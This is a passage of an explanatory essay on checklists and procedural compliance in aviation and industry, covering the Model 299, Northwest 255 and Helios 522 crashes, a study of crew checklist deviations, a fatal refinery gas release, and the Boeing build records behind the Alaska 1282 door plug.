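# Checklists and Procedural Compliance in Aviation and Manufacturing, and Their Lessons for AI Systems

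## Procedures, checklists and what it means to follow them

A procedure is a written, authorised sequence of steps for a task. Airlines, repair shops, factories and chemical works depend on procedures. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is one that everyone in an organisation must use. A checklist is a shorter written list that people use to do critical steps or to confirm that they have done them. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) found that most airlines put the everyday checklist on a simple paper card. Many also explained the items more fully in a manual, which pilots studied in training and did not open in flight. The card is of little use to a pilot who has not learned what is in the manual.

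People use checklists in two ways. One is to read each item and carry it out before going on to the next. Higgins and Boorman call this "read-and-do" in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Checklists when combined with Other Processes*, a 2016 paper in Boeing's technical journal, and recommend it for long or complex tasks that come up only occasionally. The other way is to do the job from memory and then go down the list to confirm that each item was done. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) calls a list used this way a "verification list".

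Airline pilots mostly complete steps from memory and then confirm them against a checklist, though many airlines also use read-and-do lists for jobs such as starting the engines. The argument for confirming is redundancy. A pilot who sets the wing flaps from memory and then checks them has two chances to get them right, provided the pilot looks at the flaps during the check. A read-and-do list gives only one chance, and Degani and Wiener warn that a mistake can easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence.

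Following a procedure, also called "adherence" or "compliance", means doing the work as written. A deviation is any difference between what the procedure prescribes and what someone did, whatever the reason. If the instructions for a bookcase are to fit the shelves before the back panel, someone who fits the back panel first has deviated, even if the instructions are wrong and the bookcase stands up well. A lapse is an unintended deviation, such as walking away from a cash machine without the card. A violation is an intended deviation, usually with no wish to cause harm, such as driving at 60 in a 50 zone because the road is empty.

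The research literature on aircraft repair makes the same distinction between errors and violations in slightly different terms. *Procedural Noncompliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses "failure to follow procedures" for any departure from written instructions, deliberate or not. Unintentional errors include forgotten steps, misjudgements and gaps in knowledge. According to the estimates collected in the review, between 16 and 34 per cent of failures to follow procedures are violations. The distinction matters because errors and violations have different causes and need different remedies. A reminder may help a mechanic who has forgotten a step, but it will do very little for one who has decided that the step is a waste of time.

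However, a lapse, a violation and an equipment fault can look identical from the outside. Investigators faced this problem in the accident that writers on checklists discuss most often.

### The Model 299

In 1935 the US Army Air Corps was choosing a new bomber from designs by Boeing, Douglas and Martin. Boeing's four-engined Model 299 flew faster and further than its rivals and carried more. On 30 October it took off from Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio, flown by Major Ployer Hill, an experienced Air Corps test pilot who had not flown the type before. Lieutenant Donald Putt was co-pilot, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, stood behind them. The aircraft climbed far too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, fell onto the field and burned. Hill and Tower died of their injuries.

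The cause lay in a new safety device. On the ground, wind can slam an aircraft's control surfaces about and damage them. *30 Oct 1935*, Samuel's account for the Air Force Historical Foundation, retells Putt's recollection that crews had previously held the surfaces still with a piece of wood that carried a red streamer. The Model 299 instead had internal locks that the pilot released from the cockpit, with no streamer to show that they were engaged.

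The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) reproduces the investigating board's finding that the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, was locked slightly "up". This had little visible effect during the take-off run because the aircraft could not tilt far while on the runway. Once it left the ground, at about 74 miles an hour, the force on the fixed elevator grew with the square of the airspeed and pushed the nose higher until the wing stalled. Pushing the control column forward could not move the elevator, but it did move the trim tabs, small surfaces on the elevator, which pitched the nose up further. The board thought it improbable that any pilot would discover the lock in time.

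The board left open three explanations for why the lock was engaged. No one may have tried to release it, the pilot may have pressed the handle only part of the way and left the pin in its hole, or the handle may have gone fully down and the mechanism failed. The only evidence for the third was the design itself. Later writers have been less careful. Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from?*, flatly gives the cause as pilot error, a phrase that does not appear in the board's published findings.

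Putt's testimony favours a lapse. He said that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls, and in a 1974 interview quoted by Schultz he added that "for some reason we were in a hurry". He was recalling events from nearly forty years earlier, but he had been in the right-hand seat. He also remembered that the crew "moved the controls" before the take-off run. Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, however, concludes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) that they apparently made no such check. If Putt was right, the check failed to reveal the lock, and a useful checklist would have needed a line about the lock itself.

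The Air Corps declared the Douglas bomber the winner and the Army ordered 133 of them, according to *When the Fortress Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) by Phillip Meilinger, a retired Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history. A legal loophole let the Air Corps buy 13 of the Boeings for testing. The thousands of production aircraft, known as B-17s, came later, with the war. Historians disagree with nearly all of the popular story, as told by Higgins and Boorman, in which a technicality forced the Air Corps to run the competition again, Boeing's experts wrote a set of checklists, and Boeing re-entered the same aircraft, won, and sold more than 12,000 of them.

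By Boyne's account, Air Corps personnel, not Boeing, wrote the checklists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. Schamel, in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About*, credits the pilots of the 2nd Bombardment Group in Virginia, who received twelve of the thirteen aircraft. That may well be right, but Schamel's list of who was on board the Model 299 differs from the historians' lists, so the source should be used with some caution. According to *Model 299*, a 2026 retelling from MOAA, an association of American military officers, the investigating board itself recommended the remedy, but the board's published findings contain no recommendation.

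Checklists, too, existed before 1935. Boyne traces their forerunners to 1911, when an Army airman, Benjamin Foulois, wrote a rule that the pilot and mechanic should each inspect the aircraft independently before every flight. By 1918 a British squadron commander had written a list of cockpit checks for the Bristol Fighter. The crash turned this scattered practice into routine, but only gradually. Two years later, the Royal Air Force still expected its pilots to learn their checks by heart.

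The early B-17s, flown with checklists, logged more than 9,200 hours without a major accident, according to Meilinger, and Schamel puts the distance at 1.8 million miles. That is an impressive record for an aircraft that some newspapers had called too much for one man to fly. But Schamel credits careful planning and rigorous training along with the checklists, and commanders had told the crews that one more accident would end the programme. Nobody can say how much the checklists contributed, because there was no comparable group flying without them. Meilinger is surely right that checking the locks while taxiing would have saved the Model 299, but the crew of a Gulfstream jet that crashed in 2014, also with its control lock engaged, had a checklist available.

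### Four workplaces and their rules

Most of the evidence on adherence comes from four kinds of workplace: flight decks, where two pilots operate an aircraft; maintenance hangars, where mechanics inspect and repair aircraft; assembly plants, where workers build aircraft, cars or other products from parts; and process plants. A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, turns materials into other materials in tanks and pipes, and its operators mainly control flows, temperatures and pressures. All four kinds of workplace have written procedures, but they differ in who writes the procedures and in the legal consequences of departing from them.

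An aircraft's manufacturer writes the first version of its flight-deck procedures. The airline then rewrites them to suit its own operations, and an FAA inspector assigned to that airline reviews the result. Checklists for the same type of aircraft can therefore differ widely. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that flew the Boeing 757 and found 50 checklist items between engine start and take-off at one and 13 at the other. The Code of Federal Regulations (14 C.F.R. § 121.315) requires every airline to provide approved cockpit check procedures for each type of aircraft. These procedures must spare pilots from relying on memory for the items to be checked, and "the flight crew shall follow them when operating the aircraft".

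The central rule for aircraft maintenance is 14 CFR 43.13. Under the current text, eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)*, each person who maintains an aircraft "shall use the methods, techniques, and practices prescribed in the current manufacturer's maintenance manual", the manufacturer's separate airworthiness instructions, or "other methods, techniques, and practices acceptable to the Administrator", meaning the head of the FAA. This is looser than the reading by Key and colleagues, who take the rule as a duty to follow the instructions exactly as written. A further paragraph lets an airline's own maintenance manual count as compliance, and FAA's *AC 120-77A*, a guidance circular, confirms that airlines may do the work differently from the manufacturer's information. A mechanic's procedure may therefore come from the manufacturer or from the airline. In either case, the airline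 must keep its manual current and supply the relevant sections to its maintenance staff, under eCFR's *Subpart G—Manual Requirements*.

The rule's second test is that the work, whatever the method, must leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered one. A mechanic can follow every step and still fail this test if the steps are bad.

Hazardous process plants in the United States come under two parallel rules. The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, enforces eCFR's *§ 1910.119 Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforces eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*. Both require the company to "develop and implement written operating procedures" for its own plant, with clear instructions for each phase of operation, from first start-up onwards. This requirement applies to the employer or owner, and it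 has no equivalent of the cockpit rule's "shall follow" for the worker operating the equipment.

Of the four, assembly plants have the least legal backing for their procedures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—General* (2017) opens the rules under which the FAA grants aircraft production approvals, which are permission to build a design it has already approved. The manufacturer writes the instructions for each job on the line, and the law affects them mainly through that approval. In a car factory, the documented way of doing a job, known as standard work, rests mostly on the employer's authority.

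### The claim that aviation does better

Aviation may follow its procedures more faithfully than manufacturing does, but people in many industries take this for granted. Higgins and Boorman urge laboratories and production lines to use checklists with the same dedication as test pilots. Degani and Wiener observed in 1990 that transport and chemical companies traditionally looked to aviation for guidance on such matters, and people writing procedures for AI systems may be tempted to do the same. This belief in aviation's compliance can rest on reputation alone, and flight crews have also misused checklists. Degani and Wiener count three accidents within 15 months in the late 1980s in which US investigators named such misuse among the probable causes.

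The larger problem is that the word "aviation" covers both pilots and mechanics, and mechanics seem to follow procedures less reliably. Key and colleagues report that failure to follow procedures contributed to between 40.5 and 87 per cent of maintenance-related events, depending on the study, and that the rate has held steady for two decades. Yet mechanics work on the same aircraft that pilots fly, often for the same airline and under the same regulator, and federal rules bind both groups personally to approved methods. The law and the industry's general seriousness about safety are therefore probably not enough to produce adherence.

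Those percentages describe cases in which something had already gone wrong, so they cannot show how often mechanics depart from the manual on an ordinary night. Key and colleagues also give the same range for unintentional errors alone, which suggests that the categories in the underlying studies are not clearly separated. Still, the figures are high enough to rule out treating hangars like cockpits. Mechanics work long shifts, often at night, and hand unfinished jobs over to the next crew. In those respects a hangar is more like a factory than a flight deck, and averaging pilots and mechanics together would hide the difference that might explain why some people follow procedures and others do not.

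## How a cockpit checklist is run and how it fails

Airline pilots use "normal" checklists on every flight, at set points such as engine start, taxi and landing, and separate checklists for emergencies. Pilots know that misusing an emergency checklist can turn a fault into an accident, but Degani and Wiener found that pilots do not always take the normal ones as seriously. A short-haul crew may run the same normal checklists up to ten times a day.

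The captain commands the aircraft and the first officer is second in command, but the two usually take turns flying from one trip to the next. The pilot who is not flying, called the monitoring pilot, reads out most of the checklists and watches the instruments and the other pilot for mistakes. The captain steers on the ground even when the first officer is due to fly.

### One checklist, step by step

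In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew's failure to use the taxi checklist on a DC-9-82 jet led to a crash. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), sets out the airline's rules for the checklist.

On the ground, the captain had to call for each checklist. If the call was unusually late, the first officer had to ask about it, so the crew missed a checklist only if both pilots forgot. Pilots also rely on their own cues. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener studied used permission to taxi as a cue for the taxi checklist, or passing 18,000 feet as a cue for the descent checklist. Airlines rarely write such cues into their procedures, and a busy pilot can miss them.

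The pilots may already have set the controls by the time of the call. They do this from memory, working across the panels in a fixed sequence that pilots call a "flow". At Northwest, the first officer could extend the flaps at this stage, once the aircraft was clear of the parking area. Flaps, on the back edge of the wing, and slats, on the front edge, are movable surfaces that let an aircraft fly more slowly, and airliners normally need them for take-off. A flow follows the layout of the cockpit, which makes it easy to learn and helps an interrupted pilot remember which panel comes next.

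The pilots then do the checklist by challenge and response. One pilot reads an item aloud, such as "flaps". The other looks at the control and its indicator and answers with the setting, and the reader looks as well. This guards against a step forgotten during the flow and against one pilot misreading a switch. At Northwest, the first officer both read and answered some items alone, so those items lacked the second protection.

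Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots touch each control as they check it. This keeps their eyes on the right switch on a panel where dozens look alike.

Finally, the reader announces that the checklist is complete. This call matters because a paper card looks the same whether the crew has finished it or stopped halfway. Some pilots in Degani and Wiener's study mumbled the call or left it out. The only sign that they had finished was then a hand putting the card back in its slot, which a colleague looking out of the window would have missed.

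### Length, order, interruptions and wording

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. They did not analyse the reports statistically, because many were voluntary and few described the exact checklist error. Their study is therefore useful for learning how checklists go wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

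Long checklists encouraged shortcuts. One airline's DC-9-50 checklists had 81 items for engine start, taxi and take-off, and its pilots worried about poor discipline on short flights. Some of the crews in the study read several items together and got the answers back together. Others skipped the flow and set the switches as they read, which removed the second check. But a very short checklist may go unread. Two of the six Boeing 757 crews went through most of a flight without taking the card out of its slot, and Degani and Wiener suspect they were tempted to memorise it because it was so short.

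Two reasonable aims conflict when designers decide the order of checklist items. Many designers put the flap item near the end, close to the moment when the flaps matter. Degani and Wiener would put it near the beginning, because a captain usually calls for a checklist at a quiet moment and an interruption becomes more likely as time passes. They cite Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 that crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth after taking off without flaps. The flap item came late in its taxi checklist, and the crew reached it just after a controller had cleared them onto the runway. The first officer gave the correct answer less than a second after the challenge, which left almost no time to look. For one or two items this important, Degani and Wiener suggest checking early and again just before take-off.

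Interruptions are a particular problem with paper checklists, because nothing on the card marks where the crew stopped. Some airlines told pilots to call out "hold" and name the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely did. Many kept a thumb on the card instead. One airline made its crews start again from the top, which is safe but realistic only with a short checklist. Operators in nuclear power plants are estimated to make errors on about 1% of checklist items when they have nowhere to tick them off, and on about 0.3% when they do.

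Vague wording makes it easy to answer without checking. One crew reported leaving the landing speeds from their previous flight set on the instruments. When they reached the airspeed item before the next take-off, they saw the markers in a familiar arrangement and replied "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only as they accelerated down the runway. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the actual number, which is hard to do without reading it.

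*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a later NASA study, reports that many airlines revised their checklists using this advice. Dismukes and Berman had the impression that checklist design had improved considerably, but they noted that few researchers had tested the assumptions behind it. Most of the recommendations rest on careful observation and sensible reasoning.

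### Northwest 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 left its gate at Detroit with 155 people on board. The controller then assigned the crew a shorter runway than the one they had planned for. As the captain taxied, the first officer listened to a new weather recording, missed an instruction to change radio frequency, and checked whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway. The captain then missed a turn, and another controller gave them a new route.

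The crew never ran the taxi checklist. Other Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished it within a minute or two of starting to taxi. By the time this crew had dealt with the interruptions, they were in a part of the airport where their surroundings would not normally have reminded them of it. The investigators also speculated that the first officer had delayed extending the flaps until he knew which runway they would use, since a change of runway might require a different setting.

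The flaps and slats were still retracted when the aircraft took off. It left the ground at 168 knots, slightly below its stall speed of 170 knots in that configuration, and climbed only about 45 feet before it hit a light pole beyond the runway. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground, and a four-year-old child was the only survivor from the aircraft. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 600 feet with the correct settings. A warning system that should have alerted the crew had no electrical power, and investigators could not establish why.

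The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, but a recent change had also removed a second chance to catch the mistake. Crews had once set the flaps twice, first for taxiing and then for take-off, and had checked them on the before-take-off checklist. In 1985 Republic, which then operated these jets, decided that crews should go straight to the take-off setting, and it added the flaps to the taxi checklist. In December 1986, after Northwest had bought Republic, the flaps item was removed from the before-take-off checklist with the FAA's approval. This made sense as a way to reduce work near the runway, and Degani and Wiener would later recommend checking earlier, but they also wanted the flaps checked a second time.

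The two pilots had also stopped working as a pair, so nobody was left to notice what the first officer missed. The captain called for only one of the checklists on the ground, the one before engine start. The first officer began reading without asking whether the captain was ready, and carried out some of the captain's items himself.

Two other Northwest first officers saw the take-off and said the flaps were extended. One, in the aircraft directly behind, added that this was "normal". The flight recorder showed both were wrong. They may have seen what they expected to see, and pilots can make the same mistake inside the cockpit.

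### Sixty ordinary flights

Dismukes and Berman studied how crews use checklists on flights that end safely. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 of these flights from the spare cockpit seat, at two US airlines and one foreign airline. He noted every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small, including some that were probably sensible.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring, such as a missed callout or a failure to verify a colleague's entry. The other 314 involved "primary procedures", the study's term for operating the aircraft, which includes setting its systems, navigating and talking to controllers.

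The checklist deviations fell into six types. The last column of the table gives the number that someone trapped, meaning caught and corrected.

| Checklist deviation | Number | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the flow and setting controls while reading the checklist | 48 | 1 |
| Answering without looking properly | 43 | 7 |
| Omitting an item, or doing it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
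| Starting the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Running the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not starting the checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

A checklist usually covers only part of the flow, so a pilot who skips the flow misses the rest. At one airline, the descent flow included a scan of the flight instruments for failure warnings but the checklist did not, so a pilot who went straight to the checklist never made the scan. In one case of bad timing, a captain called for the taxi checklist while approaching a runway intersection, when the first officer needed to be looking outside.

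Of the monitoring deviations, 211 were calls that came late or not at all. Most of these were the "1,000 feet to go" call, which warns that the aircraft is about to reach its assigned altitude. The researchers estimated that pilots missed it about a third of the time. Pilots had only a few seconds to make the call before an automatic chime sounded, and many let the chime prompt them. The chime is very reliable, but it uses the altitude the pilots entered, so it gives no protection if that altitude is wrong.

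Overall, someone caught and corrected 18 per cent of the deviations: 35 per cent of those in primary procedures, 14 per cent of those in checklists and 6 per cent of those in monitoring. The crews' own rate was slightly lower, because the two pilots made 129 of the 161 corrections, or about 14 per cent of all deviations. Air traffic controllers made 17, and Berman, who was obliged to speak up if he saw a serious safety problem, made 11.

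Pilots were much better at catching mistakes with visible effects. They or others corrected 14 of 18 errors on the autopilot's control panel, but only one of 113 missing verifications. Many of the uncorrected ones were probably too minor to mention. Dismukes and Berman traced the effects of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 89 per cent had no detectable effect beyond a slightly weaker safeguard, about 9 per cent put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or a misconfigured system, and about 2 per cent led to further errors.

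The landings are harder to dismiss. Airlines require an approach to be "stabilised" by a certain height, with the aircraft at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land. Otherwise, the crew must abandon the landing and climb away. Eleven approaches were unstabilised at some point. Two crews corrected the problem in time and one climbed away, but eight continued below the required height without being stabilised. All eight got the aircraft under control before touching down, one of them at only 200 feet. Such successes can lead pilots to think the rule is stricter than it needs to be, a belief that becomes dangerous when the runway is short.

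Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight but did the great majority of the steps correctly. Dismukes and Berman think they deviated in probably well below one per cent of the opportunities, but that depends on how opportunities are counted. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and the average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, or about 1.6 per cent. The figure falls below one per cent only if each item counts as several opportunities, since a pilot can fail to look, use the wrong words or give no answer.

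The study has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It had only one observer, so nobody could check his judgement. He inferred where pilots were looking from which way their heads faced, and he noticed more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. All but two of the flights came from two airlines. The crews knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. An earlier study of 314 flights found only 1.84 errors per flight, with 36 per cent of them trapped, but its observers probably did not record such minor deviations. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show whether crews had become better or worse.

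### Why experienced pilots miss things

Berman usually could not tell whether a deviation was deliberate, and he did not interview the crews about their reasons. Dismukes and Berman draw their explanations from general psychology and call them "somewhat speculative", but the explanations fit the evidence well.

Habit is the most obvious reason checklists fail. After hundreds of repetitions, a pilot can run a checklist quickly and with almost no conscious effort. Reading every line then feels slow, especially when the flight is about to leave. The pilot may answer a challenge automatically, much as people say "fine, thanks" before they have considered how they are. Habit also confuses memory. A pilot may clearly remember setting a switch when the memory is from the previous flight, a few hours earlier.

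Expectation affects what pilots see. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position a thousand times can easily see it there again when it isn't, particularly at a glance. According to Dismukes and Berman, pilots need to look at an item for about three-tenths of a second to take it in. One captain looked straight at a switch that was off and said "on".

Interruptions cause trouble partly because people are bad at prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. A pilot who postpones an item must recall it at the right moment, often without a visible reminder, while talking to a controller or steering the aircraft. Pilots find it hard to believe they could forget something as basic as the flaps, so they may take no precautions.

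Skipping a check usually has no consequences because the switch was already in the right place. Pilots know at once when they bounce a landing, but a habit of skipping checks can grow for years without their noticing. Telling them to be more disciplined will do little about this. Dismukes and Berman recommend slowing the check down, and Berman saw one first officer do so by pointing at each item on the overhead panel while calling it out.

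### Helios 522

*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes how one of the 60 flights came close to repeating a known accident. The airline had a few Boeing 737s on which the first officer had to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after engine start. On this flight the first officer forgot, perhaps because most of the fleet did not need this step. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the same panel without noticing the omission.

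Pressurisation keeps cabin air thick enough to breathe at high altitude. On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague with its pressurisation switch on manual instead of automatic. Maintenance staff had apparently left it there. AAIASB's *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), the official Greek investigation, covers unscheduled work on a rear service door the day before the flight. The crash moved the switch, but according to Code7700, a pilot-training site, a memory chip recorded that it had been on manual throughout.

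The pilots missed three chances to notice, during their preparations before the flight, the checklist before engine start and the checklist after take-off. As the aircraft climbed, a horn warned them that the air in the cabin was getting too thin. The same horn warns of incorrect take-off settings, and pilots hear it used that way in tests before every flight. The captain radioed the airline to report a take-off warning and a problem with the equipment cooling.

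The passengers' oxygen masks dropped at about 18,200 feet. The pilots kept climbing and talking to the airline until about 28,900 feet, when they stopped answering because they had passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot levelled the aircraft at 34,000 feet and flew it on to Greece, where it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

A crew can miss a wrong setting like this even when they read every line of the checklist. Berman and Dismukes imagine how it might happen. The first officer says "Pressurization?" and the captain glances at a different control on the same panel, sees that it is correct and answers "Set". After take-off the needle on a pressure gauge has moved off zero, which can happen even in manual mode, and the captain answers "Checked". Both answers are honest, but neither pilot has looked at the switch that is set wrong.

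Clearer wording might help. At one airline in the 2010 study, the single item "Pressurization" covered four switches and two indicators, and the answer was "Checked". Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting the item in two and having the pilot name the mode or read out the pressure. But splitting it makes the checklist longer, and pilots are more likely to miss an item on a long one.

The official report also reviews five earlier pressurisation incidents on other Boeing 737s. FlightGlobal's *Final report highlights four ‘active’ and four ‘latent’ failures* reports that investigators divided the causes into immediate errors, such as the missed switch, and weaknesses that existed long before the flight. The pilots made some of the errors, but unusual carelessness on their part does not explain the accident.

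### The second pilot as a check

Both accidents happened with two qualified pilots in the cockpit. A second pilot is a useful safeguard only if that pilot notices the problem and speaks up. In a 1994 review of major US airline accidents attributed to crew error, cited by Dismukes and Berman, poor monitoring or a failure to speak up contributed to 84 per cent of cases.

Captains trapped 27.9 per cent of the deviations made when the first officer was flying, while first officers trapped only 12.1 per cent of those made when the captain was flying. The observations cannot show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often, but simulator experiments suggest that reluctance to speak up is at least part of the reason. In those experiments, captains tended to give orders, while first officers tended to hint and were less likely to speak up when the correction would embarrass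 the captain.

Their reluctance is understandable, because a first officer who points out every late call may spoil the atmosphere for the rest of a trip that lasts several days, and most late calls do no harm. Captains also worry that a first officer they constantly correct may stop talking to them. In the simulator studies, pilots of both ranks most often said they stayed silent because the error seemed minor. But at the time, a minor error can look exactly like the first step towards an accident.

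Trust can be as much of a problem as deference. In one incident that Degani and Wiener quote, a first officer skipped the flap item and the crew took off without flaps. The captain admitted becoming complacent because the first officer was so competent.

Airlines have tried to address these problems with crew resource management, originally called cockpit resource management, which trains pilots in how to share work, pass on information, use authority and speak up. It treats teamwork as a skill separate from flying. Airlines also began to define monitoring as a separate job. Many renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot" and wrote at least some of the role's duties into their manuals, in line with 2003 FAA guidance.

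Some simple techniques can help first officers speak up. A captain can say before departure that mistakes are likely and that the first officer's job is to point them out. An airline can also give the monitoring pilot specific words to use, such as "20 knots fast", which are easier to say to a superior than "you are doing this wrong". Berman saw one first officer correct a captain tactfully without a script. The captain had skipped the briefing before departure and, when the checklist reached that item, asked only whether there were any questions. The first officer said a briefing would be helpful and gave it himself, and the captain joined in.

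By 2010 most airlines taught crew resource management, but the gap between captains and first officers was still similar to what earlier studies had found. Dismukes and Berman feared that cost-cutting had turned some of the training into a formality. Their study had no comparable observations from before the training began, so it cannot show how much the training had helped.

Familiarity also seems to help. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Large airlines often pair pilots who have never met, but the standard calls and responses let them work together from the first checklist. Pilots who know each other well are sometimes tempted to drop the standard wording. Degani and Wiener heard one such pilot answer the fuel item with "we are OK", which gave the other pilot no number to check.

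## How factories control work, and why the Alaska Airlines door plug lacked its bolts

Two pilots sitting side by side can check each other's work within seconds. In a factory or refinery, one shift may start a job that another finishes, and an inspector may not see it until days later. These workplaces therefore rely less on spoken checks and more on things that remain after a worker goes home, such as written instructions, padlocks, tags, permits and signed records.

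### Standard work

At an assembly station, standard work usually sets out the steps of a job, their order and the time they should take. A worker on a car line may repeat the same short job hundreds of times in a shift, and learns the sequence, much as a pilot learns a flow, instead of reading a card each time. Trainers teach from the written standard, and supervisors check the work on the floor against it.

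Aircraft take longer to build and vary more, so mechanics work more directly from the instructions. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes this process at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington. Each aircraft moves through a series of positions. At each one, mechanics follow "installation plans" that list the steps in order, and they record each step in a computer system as they finish it. Quality inspectors sign off the steps that need inspection and then the whole plan. Managers also watch and coach during "Gemba walks", named after a Japanese term for going to where the work is done.

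Workers can bypass standard work simply by doing steps in the wrong order. On the aircraft that later lost its door plug, Boeing workers fitted insulation on 1 September 2023 before they had finished the plan for checking the bare structure underneath. That check had found damaged rivets and was still open. The computer would not accept the final stamp on the unfinished plan, but it evidently did not stop workers from starting the next plan.

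### Locks and permits

Maintenance workers face a different danger, because the equipment they open may contain pressure, electricity or poison. Lockout, also called lockout/tagout, is meant to keep it safe while they work. The people who run the equipment shut off its energy supplies, release whatever is left inside, then padlock and tag the switches or valves so that nobody can turn them back on. The people doing the repair then confirm that the right things are locked, and often add their own locks. Lockout can fail if workers start without it, cut off a lock or overlook one of several energy supplies. It also protects people only from the equipment it isolates.

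A permit to work is a document authorising one job in one place for a limited time. One of the plant's operators normally issues it, the crew's foreman accepts it, and the operator closes it after checking the finished job. It names the hazards and the protective equipment, and it may include hold points, where the crew must stop until someone has made a check. A crew can bypass a permit by working past a hold point or by treating permission for one job as permission for the next. Both are easier when one permit covers many jobs.

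### Opening the right pipe

Before a crew opens a pipe, someone has to confirm it is the one named on the permit, a step safety specialists call positive identification. An operator who knows the system marks the joint, and the crew checks the mark against a list or drawing. If the mark is missing or hard to see, the crew may look for another clue.

*Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes how this happened at the Texas refinery on 10 October 2024. The refinery had two identical sets of equipment, ARU6 and ARU7, that handled hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas. They stood together and shared platforms. ARU7 was running, but operators had shut down ARU6 for maintenance, emptied it and locked its valves. A night crew from a contractor, Repcon, had then blocked its pipes with metal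 plates called blinds. The night foreman confirmed where the locked valves were and signed the tags.

On 10 October a day crew had to take out the 15 blinds. To reach a blind, a worker unbolts a flange, the joint where two lengths of pipe meet. The crew had a list and a drawing but could not identify the flanges from these alone, so operators had hung a tag for each blind. They attached 14 of the tags to the blinds themselves, but Blind 407 was hard to reach, so they hung its tag on the railing of the platform above.

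The night crew had also put red locking devices on the flanges. The procedure for ARU6 did not call for these, but the crew had been using them in a neighbouring unit. The day crew came from that unit too, and looked for either a tag or a locking device to find the next flange.

That morning an operator walked the day crew round the blinds and showed them that the pipes at the first 13 held no pressure. He left the last two for later because the permit required an operator to be present when the crew opened them. He watched the crew remove 12 blinds, then left to do other work. The foreman believed he had verbal permission to continue. In the afternoon the operator briefed his replacement and went home, and no operator was present when two workers reached Blind 407.

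The workers did not see the tag on the railing. They saw a locking device on an ARU7 flange, five feet from the correct one, and began to unbolt that flange. Repcon had done the same job on ARU7 a week earlier, which may explain how the device got there. The workers were breathing piped air and could not smell the leak. They had taken off their personal gas detectors, which the refinery did not require people to wear with piped air.

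At 4.23 pm the flange burst open. One of the two workers collapsed and died about 30 feet away. The gas drifted into the next unit and killed another contractor about 250 feet from the leak. About 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulfide escaped in just under an hour.

The lockout had made the ARU6 pipe safe, but it did not protect a crew opening ARU7. The hold point was a sound precaution, but it was one instruction in a permit that covered all 15 blinds, and the CSB found that the crew overlooked it. If the last two blinds had required a separate permit, the crew would probably have gone back to an operator before starting on them. The CSB also found that many of the refinery's written policies matched good industry practice, but managers and operators often misunderstood them or did not know about them.

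Refineries and chemical plants had no industry standard for marking equipment before opening it, although health care and utilities have their own. The CSB asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines. In the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release* (2026), lead investigator Tyler Nelson calls for both operators and contractors to verify the markings before anyone opens a pipe. That would be close to challenge and response in a cockpit.

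### The build record

A build record lists each step in building one particular aircraft, the stamp of the person who did it, the inspections, and any faults and repairs. When Boeing workers find a fault, they open a record describing it and an order setting out the repair. They link both to the plan they were working on, and they cannot close that plan until the repair is complete.

Boeing also normally requires a "removal record" when someone removes or loosens part of an installation that an inspector has already accepted. The person doing the work usually creates this record, which cancels the earlier approval, lists the steps needed to put everything back and specifies the inspections that must follow. A quality inspector gives the final sign-off.

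The weakness is that the computer can require a new inspection only if someone reports having disturbed the part. If a mechanic opens something without recording it, the old approval stands.

### Five rivets

On 1 September 2023, Boeing workers found damaged rivets in the frame just ahead of the left door plug. A door plug is a panel, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that fills an opening in the fuselage when an airline does not need an emergency exit there. Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage, and one of its suppliers had installed the rivets, so Spirit's staff at Renton had to fix them.

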